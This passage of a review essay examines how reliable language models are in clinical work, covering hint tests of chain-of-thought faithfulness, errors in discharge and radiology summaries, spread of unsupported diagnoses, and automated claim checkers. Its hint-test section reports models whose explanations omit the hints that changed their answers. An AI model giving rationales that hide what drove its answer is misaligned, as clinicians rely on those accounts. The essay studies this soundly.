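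These rates also depend on the counting method. For hints that tested whether a model would defer to someone's opinion, a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while an automatic procedure that included keyword searches found it in 97.3%. A keyword search can overcount because a model may mention a professor's opinion without admitting that it influenced the answer. Because of such differences, the 69.7% in *Lie to Me* doesn't show that newer models are more honest than ChatGPT-5 or GPT-4o. It is also hard to compare with results from the earlier hint tests that Barez and colleagues cite.

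### An unmentioned hint may work through the stated reasons

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that researchers conclude too much from hint tests. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava reproduced the usual result with prompts such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". In at least 80% of cases where a small model switched to the suggested answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the suggestion. But when they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. The models had therefore used some of the reasoning that counts as unfaithful under the hint test.

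Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that Mrs Brandt's model gives pneumonia a probability of 40% when it reads her record without the family doctor's letter and reasons from that. If the researchers add the letter but keep the old reasoning, the probability rises to 60%. If they remove the letter again but paste in the reasoning that the model wrote after reading it, the probability is 65%. Then

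Direct effect of the letter = 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points

Indirect effect, through the reasoning = 65% − 40% = 25 percentage points

The reasoning might never mention the letter but still help produce the answer, for example if it described the crackles as a sign of infection where the first version had attributed them to heart failure. When Zaman and Srivastava tested their small models with the professor's opinion, they found an indirect effect for every model and set of questions. Some chains raised the probability of the suggested answer, and some lowered the probability of the alternatives.

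This is a good reason not to call every such rationale a story made up after the fact. The stated reasons contributed to the answer, but the letter influenced which reasons the model gave. That would hardly reassure Mrs Brandt's doctor, who may take the model's reading of the crackles as independent support for the family doctor's suspicion, when the model read them that way because of the suspicion.

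Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions come from limited space and would disappear if models had more attempts. They generated up to 128 answers per question and calculated the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint:

Chance of at least one mention = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers that followed the hint, c is how many of them mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For one model, Gemma, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts when the hint was the professor's opinion. For the two other small models, it stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

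This measure can make explanations that mention the hint seem more common than they are. If 2 of 20 explanations mention it, a single explanation has a 10% chance of doing so, but the chance that at least one of 16 drawn from those 20 does is about 97%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if the mentions were random, the increases should have been similar for every kind of hint. That may be right about the models, but a doctor normally reads only one explanation, so the 10% figure is more relevant to her.

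Their experiments used general knowledge questions and models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising when a chain mentioned a hint. It found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. But they reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their analyses using only chains that contained none of the hint's words. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

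### Ratings by doctors and laypeople

Afolabi and colleagues also asked five doctors and ten laypeople to rate the models' answers to 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. They rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The doctors gave ChatGPT 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The laypeople saw little difference in trustworthiness, giving ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91. They found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand (4.20), but the doctors considered them the least complete (2.98).

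The paper presents the doctors' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but the doctors rated qualities such as logical consistency, accuracy and completeness, not whether an explanation gave the real reason for the answer. They rated ChatGPT highest overall, yet its explanations in the hint test never mentioned the wrong hints it followed. The two experiments used different questions, so they don't show that any particular highly rated explanation was unfaithful. They do show that a model whose explanations doctors rate highly can still leave out the cause of its answers on other questions.

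The exact scores are unreliable because there were so few raters and they agreed only moderately. The laypeople were also about 25 years old on average, much younger than most hospital patients.

### From exam questions to patients' records

All the medical tests of faithfulness above used exam-style questions, which differ from clinical work in ways that affect the results. An exam question is short, its author chose each detail for a purpose, and its one correct answer appears in a list of options. Mrs Brandt's doctor starts without a list, and Mrs Brandt may have both pneumonia and worsening heart failure.

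Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases. Faithfulness may also differ between exam questions and real cases, though it is hard to say in which direction. A difficult case might force a model to rely more on its written reasoning, but a long record also contains more information that could influence the answer without appearing in the rationale. Jiang and colleagues found no test of faithfulness that used long patient records and free-text answers. Their review wasn't systematic and missed *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, so such a test may exist.

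Ablation would be harder with a real record. Mrs Brandt's fever may appear in the ambulance report, the nursing chart, the admission note and every later summary. Deleting it from the admission note alone would show very little. If it were deleted everywhere, the record might show her receiving paracetamol for no apparent reason, and the model might infer the fever from the drug.

Hint tests transfer better because records already contain suggested diagnoses. A hospital could give the model Mrs Brandt's record 20 times with the words "?pneumonia" and 20 times without them. Suppose the model answers pneumonia 18 times with the words and 9 times without them, then 17 times in another 20 runs with the words. The difference between 18 and 17 is a rough measure of chance variation, so most of the drop to 9 must come from removing the words. The staff could then count how many of the rationales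 for pneumonia mention the letter.

A large effect wouldn't mean the model was wrong to use the letter. The family doctor has known Mrs Brandt for years and may have examined her that morning, so the doctor's suspicion is evidence, unlike an exam hint that names a randomly chosen wrong option. The hospital would also need to repeat the test with letters that suggest the wrong diagnosis, to find out how often the model follows them and whether its rationales give the doctor reading them any warning.

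## Whether summaries say what the record says

Anyone with access to Mrs Brandt's record can compare a summary with it, whereas finding out what produced a model's answer takes repeated experiments. Studies that compare models' medical texts with their sources report error rates from about 1% to nearly 50%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the studies count as an error.

### Four kinds of error

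An unsupported statement adds something that the source doesn't bear out. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records from general practice, describes a summary that reported a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". The dose had gone up only because the patient had tolerated a lower one, and the doctor had not yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The model had replaced the real reason with the usual reason for raising a dose, which few readers would question.

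An inaccuracy changes something that the source does contain. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego. One physician noticed that the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve was described as severe in a cardiology note but moderate in the summary. (The paper's discussion reverses the two descriptions.) Doctors may replace a severely narrowed valve but usually monitor a moderately narrowed one.

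Another physician in the same study reported that the summary left out that the patient was having tests for a possible kidney transplant, although one of the notes given to the model listed this.

A summary can also mislead by how it selects and arranges true statements. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a summary that correctly said a patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones, but didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the tablets were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume the tablets were the rest of the treatment and might stop them too early. The physician thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk.

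The antibiotics summary also omitted facts, but in this case the omission changed the meaning of the facts that remained. A doctor who checked each sentence against the record would have found nothing wrong.

Some papers divide errors differently. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses only two categories, omissions and errors of commission, and the second includes contradictions and inventions. *Large language models in healthcare* lists consequential omissions as a type of hallucination. A "hallucination rate" from one paper may therefore include errors that another paper counts separately.

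### The Stanford pilot

The antibiotics case comes from a pilot on a 24-bed Stanford unit between August and October 2025. Every night, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a summary of each patient's stay, and the unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* explains that the system first drafted each summary from the patient's history, examination and latest note. It then revised the summary using the other notes in chronological order, cross-checked it and added citations.

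In ten weeks the system produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57% of their final summaries. They gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts would have had no potential for harm even without editing. Another 11 had some potential for mild harm, which the physicians considered unlikely in nine cases, and one was the antibiotics summary. (Stanford University's news article gives 21 drafts with potential for mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110.)

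The 100 drafts were not a random sample. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they had used but only 12 of the 165 they had not used. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, the error rates across all drafts would be higher than these. The physicians may also have missed some errors, especially omissions.

According to the researchers, quoted in TechTarget, some drafts omitted the plans for stable long-term conditions, and some mentioned important details without enough emphasis. Others did not fully convey "diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". This last problem makes a summary more like a constructed narrative, because the case looks simpler than it was.

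Suppose that on Mrs Brandt's first night her doctors couldn't decide between pneumonia and worsening heart failure. They gave her antibiotics and a higher dose of a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid. She recovered, and nobody found out which treatment had helped. The model then writes: "Admitted with pneumonia. Treated with antibiotics and diuretics, with good recovery." The record does contain the treatments, the recovery and the word "pneumonia", but the summary leaves out the doctors' doubt, so the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis. If Mrs Brandt later becomes breathless again, her family doctor may prescribe another antibiotic when she needs more of the diuretic.

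If the model would have written the same sentences for a clear case of pneumonia, those sentences give the family doctor no evidence about how sure the hospital was.

The Stanford researchers point out that physicians could identify the omissions during review and that the missing content didn't alter immediate decisions. That is more reassuring for the hospital, where the reviewing physicians knew their patients or could consult their notes, than for a family doctor who receives only the summary. The pilot also had no comparison group of summaries written entirely by physicians, so it is unclear whether the model dropped doubts more often than they do.

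The drafts lose some information, but they can also highlight useful details. April Liang, a physician who took part in the research, found them especially useful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about.

### How often, and per what?

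Omissions also outnumbered inventions in San Diego. Kahl and colleagues analysed comments on 147 summaries and found 46 about missing information but only 5 about hallucinations or other erroneous statements. Another 27 were about technical limits, mainly that the system could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. For one patient, this left room for just two notes. The system used the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, and current models can take in far more text. But a higher limit would not have prevented the omission of the transplant tests, because the model had received the relevant note.

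For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams, Bains and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise 100 emergency visits. Kahl and colleagues report that 47% of the summaries omitted clinically relevant information. They also cite a study of 450 clinical notes that found much lower rates, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions.

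Such figures are hard to compare unless they have the same unit. If 1.47% of sentences were unsupported and the errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a summary of 20 sentences would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 0.26

So the same performance could appear as an error rate of 1.5% or 26%. Omissions are harder to count by sentence because a missing fact has no sentence in the summary. Researchers have to divide by something else, such as the number of facts the summary should have contained, but clinicians may disagree about which facts those are. An emergency doctor and a family doctor need different information from the same record, and Kahl and colleagues suspect that using one prompt for both contributed to the omissions.

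If omissions are more common than inventions, a reader should treat what a summary mentions differently from what it doesn't. A mention of a penicillin rash is good evidence that the record contains one. To illustrate the effect of a missing mention with hypothetical figures, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a recorded drug allergy and the summaries mention it for 80 of them. The other 920 summaries mention no allergy, but 20 of them belong to patients who have one on record. When a summary mentions no allergy, the probability of a recorded one therefore falls from 10% to about 2%. That is fairly strong evidence that the record contains no allergy, but a doctor who is about to give penicillin shouldn't accept a risk of one in 46 when she can open the record.

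### What readers' preferences show

People also make mistakes when they write summaries, so a fair test compares their summaries with a model's. Researchers at Stony Brook University compared a summary written by people with one generated by a language model for each of 60 long, complex internal medicine stays, which lasted 7 to 21 days. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that physicians preferred the model's version for 95% of the stays. They rated it higher for accuracy, completeness and readability, and found fewer omissions in it. Head Topics' *AI Discharge Summaries Improve Accuracy And Clinician Satisfaction At Stony Brook* (2026) adds that both hospital doctors and primary care physicians assessed the pairs, and that clinicians helped design the system around what doctors need to know after discharge.

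These results count against the idea that models necessarily leave out more than people do. A hurried doctor condensing three weeks of notes will probably miss a good deal. However, reviewers found errors in both kinds of summary, and the difference in the estimated severity or likelihood of harm was not statistically significant. That doesn't show the two are equally safe, because 60 stays are too few to compare the rates of rare, dangerous errors.

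The preference is weaker evidence of accuracy than the separate ratings. A reader may prefer a summary because it is well organised, even if one dose in it is wrong. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), a study of 100 shorter stays at the University of California, San Francisco, physicians liked the model's summaries as much as those written by physicians, although the model's contained more errors. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the model's text was more coherent and concise but less comprehensive. Reviewers apparently let the coherence and concision make up for the errors.

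The amount of editing a summary needs is also a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. On average, they changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the text other physicians had written, yet the model's accounts contained more invented details. Correcting "moderate" to "severe" changes only one word, so it may add less to these percentages than tidying a rambling but accurate paragraph.

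Total scores can hide similar trade-offs, as well as differences in trust that could matter on a ward. In a Dutch hospital, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a median total of 14 out of 15 for both the model's and the physicians' summaries. The model's were less complete (4.5 against 5) but more concise (5 against 4.5), and correctness was similar. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

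The Dutch and Stony Brook results disagree about which kind of summary is more complete. The length of the stays, the design of the systems and how carefully the doctors at each hospital wrote may explain the difference. Other comparisons are also mixed. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a model's one-line summaries scored higher than physicians' for accuracy and completeness, though reviewers thought the physicians' versions gave more context. In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, which covered 20 patients in children's orthopaedics, people's summaries scored 5.2 and the model's 4.5, with the largest gap in the description of the accident. A hospital can't infer from any one of these studies how its own system will compare with its own doctors.

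A reader can approve a summary even after noticing an error in it. Kahl and colleagues found that physicians sometimes rated a summary positively on the required form and then criticised it in the comments. A study that collected only the ratings would have missed those criticisms.

### Reports rewritten for patients

Many patients can now read their scan reports online, but radiologists write those reports for other doctors. Researchers at the University of Sheffield reviewed 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, in which language models rewrote such reports in plainer words. The studies covered more than 12,000 reports, according to Eastern Eye's *AI could make medical scan reports twice as easy for patients*. The rewriting lowered the reading level from a university student's to that of a child aged 11 to 13, and readers found the new versions almost twice as easy to understand.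 Doctors who checked the new versions found errors in about 1%, including wrong diagnoses.

This is far below the 20% of Stanford drafts with inaccuracies, perhaps because the tasks differ. A radiology report is one short document with one author, while a hospital summary has to combine many notes that may contradict one another. The studies may also have used different thresholds for an error. Even at 1%, a hospital that sent out 50,000 rewritten reports a year would send about 500 with errors. Few patients could recognise the errors, since a patient who needs the plain version can't easily check it against the original.

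Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested whether models indicate when they are unsure, using questions about reports instead of rewrites. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with only the report and once with details such as the patient's age and insurance, for a total of 12,000 answers. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the grades.

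The grader found clinically significant errors in about 1% of the answers. The model had rated its confidence at 8 or higher in 88% of those errors, though the exact percentage is doubtful because the paper reports 131 serious errors in one place and 146 in another. But the models gave nearly all their answers high confidence, so it is more useful to compare confident answers with all answers. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of the confident answers were wrong or incomplete, the same as for all its answers. High confidence had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gave the patient no reason to trust an answer more.

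The models did best on the meaning of medical terms, where 98.1% of answers were accurate and complete, and worst on questions classed as "diagnostic confidence", where 82.3% were. The lower score may be unrelated to the doubts missing from the Stanford summaries, because this class may not be mainly about uncertainty. One of its sample questions is about where a broken rib is and how big the break is.

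That sample question also shows how a patient's assumption can enter an answer. The report concluded that there had been no relevant change since the previous image. Grok replied that the report did not confirm a fracture when it had only the report, but when it also had the patient's details, it explained how such a fracture heals, "especially at age 87", and mentioned Medicare cover. Across all the pairs of answers, adding these details made 317 of 6,000 worse. But the models' overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, so roughly 270 other answers improved. The rib answer is a striking error, but most of the changes may have had little to do with stereotypes about old age.

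Some errors were falsely reassuring. One patient had a dislocated hip and four broken ribs, the latter described in the report, but GPT-4o mini wrote that "there are no serious fractures detected". Three radiologists initially scored this answer 2, 3 and 3 out of 3, then lowered all three scores to 1 after reading Gemini's explanation of the error. Their initial scores show that specialists can miss errors in a fluent answer. The final human grades were also not fully independent of Gemini, whose grading they were meant to check, although in this case the radiologists could confirm its objection in the report.

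All three models are old by current standards, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. Researchers would need to test separately whether newer models' confidence ratings are more informative, because a model can become more accurate and still give every answer a 9.

### A statement without its source

Sometimes a statement looks invented although the record supports it. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes an experienced general practitioner in Shenzhen who used an assistant he believed was based on DeepSeek. One hospital patient had either an inflammation of the spinal cord or an immune disorder that causes blood clots. The assistant supported its diagnosis with an MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1", an unusually bright area near the lower end of the spinal cord. The doctor didn't remember this from the radiology reports and took it for a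 hallucination. He later found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

The assistant had not indicated which document the finding came from, or its date, which made a supported statement look false. The same omission can also make a weak statement look strong. If the assistant presents a neurologist's mention of an MRI finding in the same way as the radiologist's report of the scan, a reader can't tell how much weight to give each one. Without a source, the reader also can't tell whether a sentence repeats something in the record or is the assistant's own inference.

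For Mrs Brandt, "pneumonia" might come from a radiologist's description of her X-ray, the family doctor's "?pneumonia", or the model itself, which are very different grounds for using the word. The doctor in Shenzhen had to search the notes and consult specialists to find out how well supported the assistant's claim was, which took up time the assistant was supposed to save. His experience comes from three selected cases with one system, so it can't show how common the problem is. Links to sources could reduce the problem if they identify the type of document as well as its location.

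### When the summary becomes part of the record

The problem grows once a doctor signs a summary and files it, because later readers, now including language models, may treat its contents as findings about the patient. Stanford's physicians used model text in 219 discharge summaries during the pilot, and the system stayed in routine use for another six months. No one has followed such text through several years of real records, but Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci simulated part of the process in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026).

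The researchers took 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of records written before language models were used in documentation. In the first experiment, one model summarised the notes so far, and the researchers inserted these summaries between the original notes. A second model then read the whole record and wrote an account of the stay. The inserted text made up between 5% and 50% of the record. To separate the effect of the summaries from that of extra length, the researchers also made versions with equally long passages of copied notes or standard hospital phrases.

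The model-written summaries made the final accounts slightly worse, while the other additions had little effect. When inserted summaries made up half the record, a model acting as judge rated the accounts' accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied snippets filled the same space. That difference is about half the usual variation in a single account's rating between runs. But in a smaller test, where summaries made up 25% of the record, all seven models that read the records wrote accounts less similar to the doctor's own.

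The inserted summaries repeated certain facts and left out others, which probably affected what the second model gave weight to. Its accounts became longer and contained more claims that weren't in the doctor's account. The wording of the summaries doesn't seem to have been the cause, since the accounts hardly changed when a model only rephrased copied notes and kept their content. The added claims were not necessarily false, since the doctor may have left out true details on purpose, and the share of claims that contradicted the doctor's account barely changed.

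The second experiment concerned what Liu and colleagues call diagnostic overcall, recording a possible diagnosis that the facts don't support. In their example, a doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" about a cancer patient. The doctor isn't worried about recurrence, but the patient has asked about it many times and the note is for colleagues. A model may treat the phrase as a diagnosis that the doctor is still considering.

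The researchers had a model rephrase a passage in a note and then add an unsupported diagnosis to it as a possibility. They compared the accounts that a second model wrote from the two versions of the record:

Propagation rate = pairs in which only the account of the altered record mentions the diagnosis / all pairs

For the main model, the rate was 24.6% when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it rarely does. The other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The second model almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and very rarely stated it as fact. Overall quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would probably not notice the added diagnosis.

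A clinician reviewed 24 pairs and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be real overcalls, because many of the others were reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 appeared in the later account, and the clinician thought five of those could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Half of the pairs were selected because the diagnosis seemed to have spread, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often overcalls spread.

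Most of these errors can't be blamed on the second model, which followed its instructions to use only the notes and preserve their degree of certainty. The two models rated highest for accuracy passed on the most added diagnoses. The Stanford physicians criticised summaries for dropping competing diagnoses, but a model that reliably keeps them will also keep those that should never have been in the record. If an earlier model had added "possible pulmonary embolism" to Mrs Brandt's record, a comparison of her summary with the record would find full support for it. The doctor who signs the first note is best placed to stop the error.

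### Fabricated advice in a discharge note

Liu and colleagues' models could not easily detect that a plausible diagnosis was unsupported. A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether models accept claims that medical knowledge should lead them to reject. The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* reports that the researchers gave 20 models real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. They analysed the responses to more than a million prompts.

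The models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, with rates of almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while some others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims.

Trusting hospital notes more than Reddit posts is sensible, since a recommendation in a discharge note is usually right. The gap between 47% and 9% also doesn't measure the effect of the source alone, because the claims differed. Models have probably seen rebuttals of common health myths during training, but no rebuttals exist for recommendations that researchers have just invented. A cleaner test would put the same false claim in both a discharge note and a Reddit post. Still, models were also more likely to agree when the prompt was written as if by a senior clinician who endorsed the recommendation, which suggests that apparent authority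 has some effect.

This also makes omissions more dangerous. Suppose Mrs Brandt's discharge summary leaves out her penicillin rash, and another hospital admits her a year later with only that summary. A model there drafts an admission note that reads "no known drug allergies". Nothing in the documents it received contradicts this, and the next doctor will read it in a hospital note. The 2011 entry is still in the first hospital's record, but nobody treating her will see it unless someone requests it.

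## Checking the text against the record

Comparing a summary with a long record is slow, so developers have tried to automate it. Most of their systems follow the same procedure. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. The system then searches the record for passages relevant to each claim. A second model, or the same one with new instructions, compares the claim with those passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. The system then reports the share of claims with each label.

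Suppose that Mrs Brandt also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, and takes apixaban, an anticoagulant (a drug that makes blood less likely to clot). In hospital a stomach ulcer starts to bleed, so her doctors stop the apixaban. A model drafts her discharge summary, which contains ten claims:

| Claim in the summary | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| She came to hospital with pneumonia. | Supported |
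| She has heart failure. | Supported |
| Her X-ray showed consolidation in the right lower lobe. | Supported |
| She completed a course of doxycycline. | Supported |
| Her potassium rose to 6.1 mmol/L. | Supported |
| Her doctors stopped spironolactone. | Supported |
| Her doctors stopped apixaban. | Supported |
| She went home on the eighth day. | Supported |
| She needed oxygen for three days. | Contradicted (it was one day) |
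| She lives with her daughter. | Not found |

Precision is the share of the summary's claims that have support:

Precision = claims supported / claims made = 8/10 = 80%

Coverage requires a second list, of the important facts in the record. Suppose a doctor lists twelve and finds nine of them in the summary:

Coverage = important facts included / important facts in the record = 9/12 = 75%

Eight supported claims can include nine facts because "completed a course of doxycycline" covers two facts, which antibiotic she had and that she needs no more of it. The three missing facts are the penicillin rash, the bleeding ulcer and a potassium test due in a week.

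If the hospital deletes the two faulty claims, precision rises to 100% and coverage stays at 75%. The summary still correctly states that her doctors stopped apixaban, but it doesn't give the reason. Her family doctor knows that she needs protection against strokes, so he may mistake the change for an oversight and prescribe apixaban again before the ulcer has healed. A claim checker can't detect the missing reason, because every claim in the summary is correct.

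Both measures also count all items equally. A summary with eleven of the twelve facts would have 92% coverage even if the missing fact was the ulcer. Adding ten true but trivial claims to the first draft would raise its precision from 80% to 90%, even though both errors would remain.

### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on the records of 100 patients in MIMIC-III. Their system splits both the summary and the record into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the record that seem relevant and passes them to the model Llama 3.1 70B, along with the date and type of the note each one came from. The model then labels the summary statement "supported", "not supported" (which includes partly supported) or "not addressed", and writes a reason.

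One of the summaries concerned a 77-year-old man with an infection of the bile ducts. VeriFact found support for 27 of its 30 claims. It rejected a claim that doctors had intubated him (put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for a procedure. Septic shock often leads to intubation, so the mistake was easy to miss.

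To test the system, the researchers took 13,290 statements from summaries written by doctors and by Llama. Three clinicians labelled each statement, the majority decided, and further physicians settled 478 disagreements. The results for the model's summaries were:

| Unit | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

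Chung and colleagues compare VeriFact's 92.7% with the clinicians' 88.5% and suggest that it checks facts better than the average clinician. But the first figure is for sentences and the second for atomic claims. The comparison is also unfair to the clinicians, because it measures them against each other, mistakes included, while it measures VeriFact against a majority label that has lost many individual mistakes. If each clinician gives the right label with probability p, and they make their mistakes independently, two of them agree with a probability of roughly p². For atomic claims this gives

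p ≈ √0.885 ≈ 0.94

and for sentences about 0.92. On this rough estimate, VeriFact matches a clinician on sentences but does somewhat worse on atomic claims.

Overall agreement is also a lenient measure, because a checker that approves everything scores 90% if 90% of the claims have support. The clinicians had the most trouble finding errors. When at least one of the three chose "not supported" for an atomic claim in a model's summary, average agreement was 34%. If one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so all three can rarely have agreed that a claim lacked support. It is hard to measure how many unsupported claims a checker misses when experts disagree about which claims those are.

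VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors. Agreement was about 79% even when the two negative labels were merged. The doctors had spoken to their patients and seen notes that MIMIC-III doesn't contain, so some of what they wrote had no support in the available record. Chung and colleagues think agreement may also fall when a doctor edits a model's draft. If Mrs Brandt's doctor corrects the last claim to "She lives alone", which the doctor knows from talking to her, VeriFact may flag that sentence even though it is the one the doctor is surest of.

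Splitting the text into atomic claims can introduce errors too. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, followed by the conditions they had ruled out, including an infection around the eye. The splitting model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test can't show. Checking whole sentences avoids this problem but works badly with doctors' notes, which are full of fragments, instructions and questions. About 20% of the sentences from doctors' summaries made no checkable statement, compared with 0.4% of the atomic claims.

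### Grading the risk of an error

A wrong discharge date lowers precision as much as a wrong drug. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) therefore had 12 physicians grade 840 model-written texts by risk, from 1 (none) to 4 (high), with 3 and 4 counted as unsafe. The physicians also counted omissions as errors. The texts included consultation notes, simplified radiology reports and Spanish translations.

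In one example, a chest X-ray report found no opacity "to suggest a pneumonia", but the model's summary read "No air space opacity. Suggestive of pneumonia." The physician gave the summary the highest risk grade. A model used to check the summary gave it a 2 and flagged the correct statement, "No air space opacity".

The researchers then trained models to grade such texts without using physicians' labels. GPT-4o wrote a sound version and a deliberately damaged version of each text, and then graded the damage in both. Each pair received a score for how well these grades fitted the intended damage:

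Score = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

Here δ is the intended damage on a scale from 0 to 1, c is the damage that GPT-4o found in the sound version, and d is the damage it found in the damaged version. Pairs that scored at least 0.9 went into the training set. The filter is fairly loose. If the intended damage was 0.67 (moderate risk) and GPT-4o found 0.33 (low risk) in the damaged version and none in the sound one, the pair scores 0.96. It stays in the training set even though 0.67 and 0.33 fall on opposite sides of the line between safe and unsafe.

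| Model | Unsafe texts caught, before and after training | Safe texts passed, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9%, then 92% | 96%, then 56% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86%, then 84% | 64%, then 75% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 78%, then 85% | 81%, then 83% |
| GPT-4o | 84%, then 79% | 86%, then 91% |

Training improved GPT-4o's grading on the four-level scale. Aali and colleagues found the model no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five points, on 90 texts that several physicians had graded. But the trained GPT-4o missed more unsafe texts than the untrained one, and missing an unsafe text is more dangerous than flagging a safe one.

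More than half of the test texts were unsafe, because the researchers had asked the writing model to put errors into many of them. Hospital drafts should be unsafe less often. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe and a hospital checks them all with the untrained GPT-4o. It would flag about 84 of the unsafe drafts and 125 of the safe ones, so 60% of its warnings would be false alarms. It would pass about 791 drafts, of which 16 or 17 would be unsafe. A draft that passed would therefore have about a 2% chance of being unsafe, compared with 10% before the check. So a pass is evidence that a draft is safe, provided that the model catches natural errors as easily as the ones the researchers asked for.

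### Whether a citation supports the claim

Some systems attach a source to each statement so that readers can check it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. It reports that a project called SourceCheckup examined whether sources supported models' medical answers. Working links did not guarantee that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the system had retrieved documents before writing it.

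Suppose Mrs Brandt's summary reads "Her doctors stopped apixaban because of a fall" and cites her medication chart. The chart shows that they stopped the drug, but not why. A doctor who opens it and sees apixaban crossed out may well think she has confirmed the whole sentence. A citation can also support a claim and still be inadequate. Mrs Brandt's chart from her first day in hospital supports "She takes apixaban", but it was out of date by the time she went home.

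A program can easily confirm that a source exists, or that a quotation appears in it, as EviGen's does, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgement. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that systems need to trace and correct each claim separately, because answers can contain false statements even when a model has good documents to work from.

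Doctors who use these systems don't necessarily check claims one at a time. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors from the United States and the Netherlands described relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, or challenging the model with further questions. Some also looked at the references. One Dutch doctor used the search tool Perplexity because it lists its sources, and checking sources gave doctors a sense of security. They described judging a source's reliability and methods. That helps with the third question, but a reliable source may not support the sentence that cites it.

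### When a model is the judge

In most of these systems, a language model decides whether a passage supports a claim. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that compared such models' judgements with clinicians'. In one, by Croxford and colleagues, a model scored summaries of patients' records for nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. Its scores agreed well with the clinicians' (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement).

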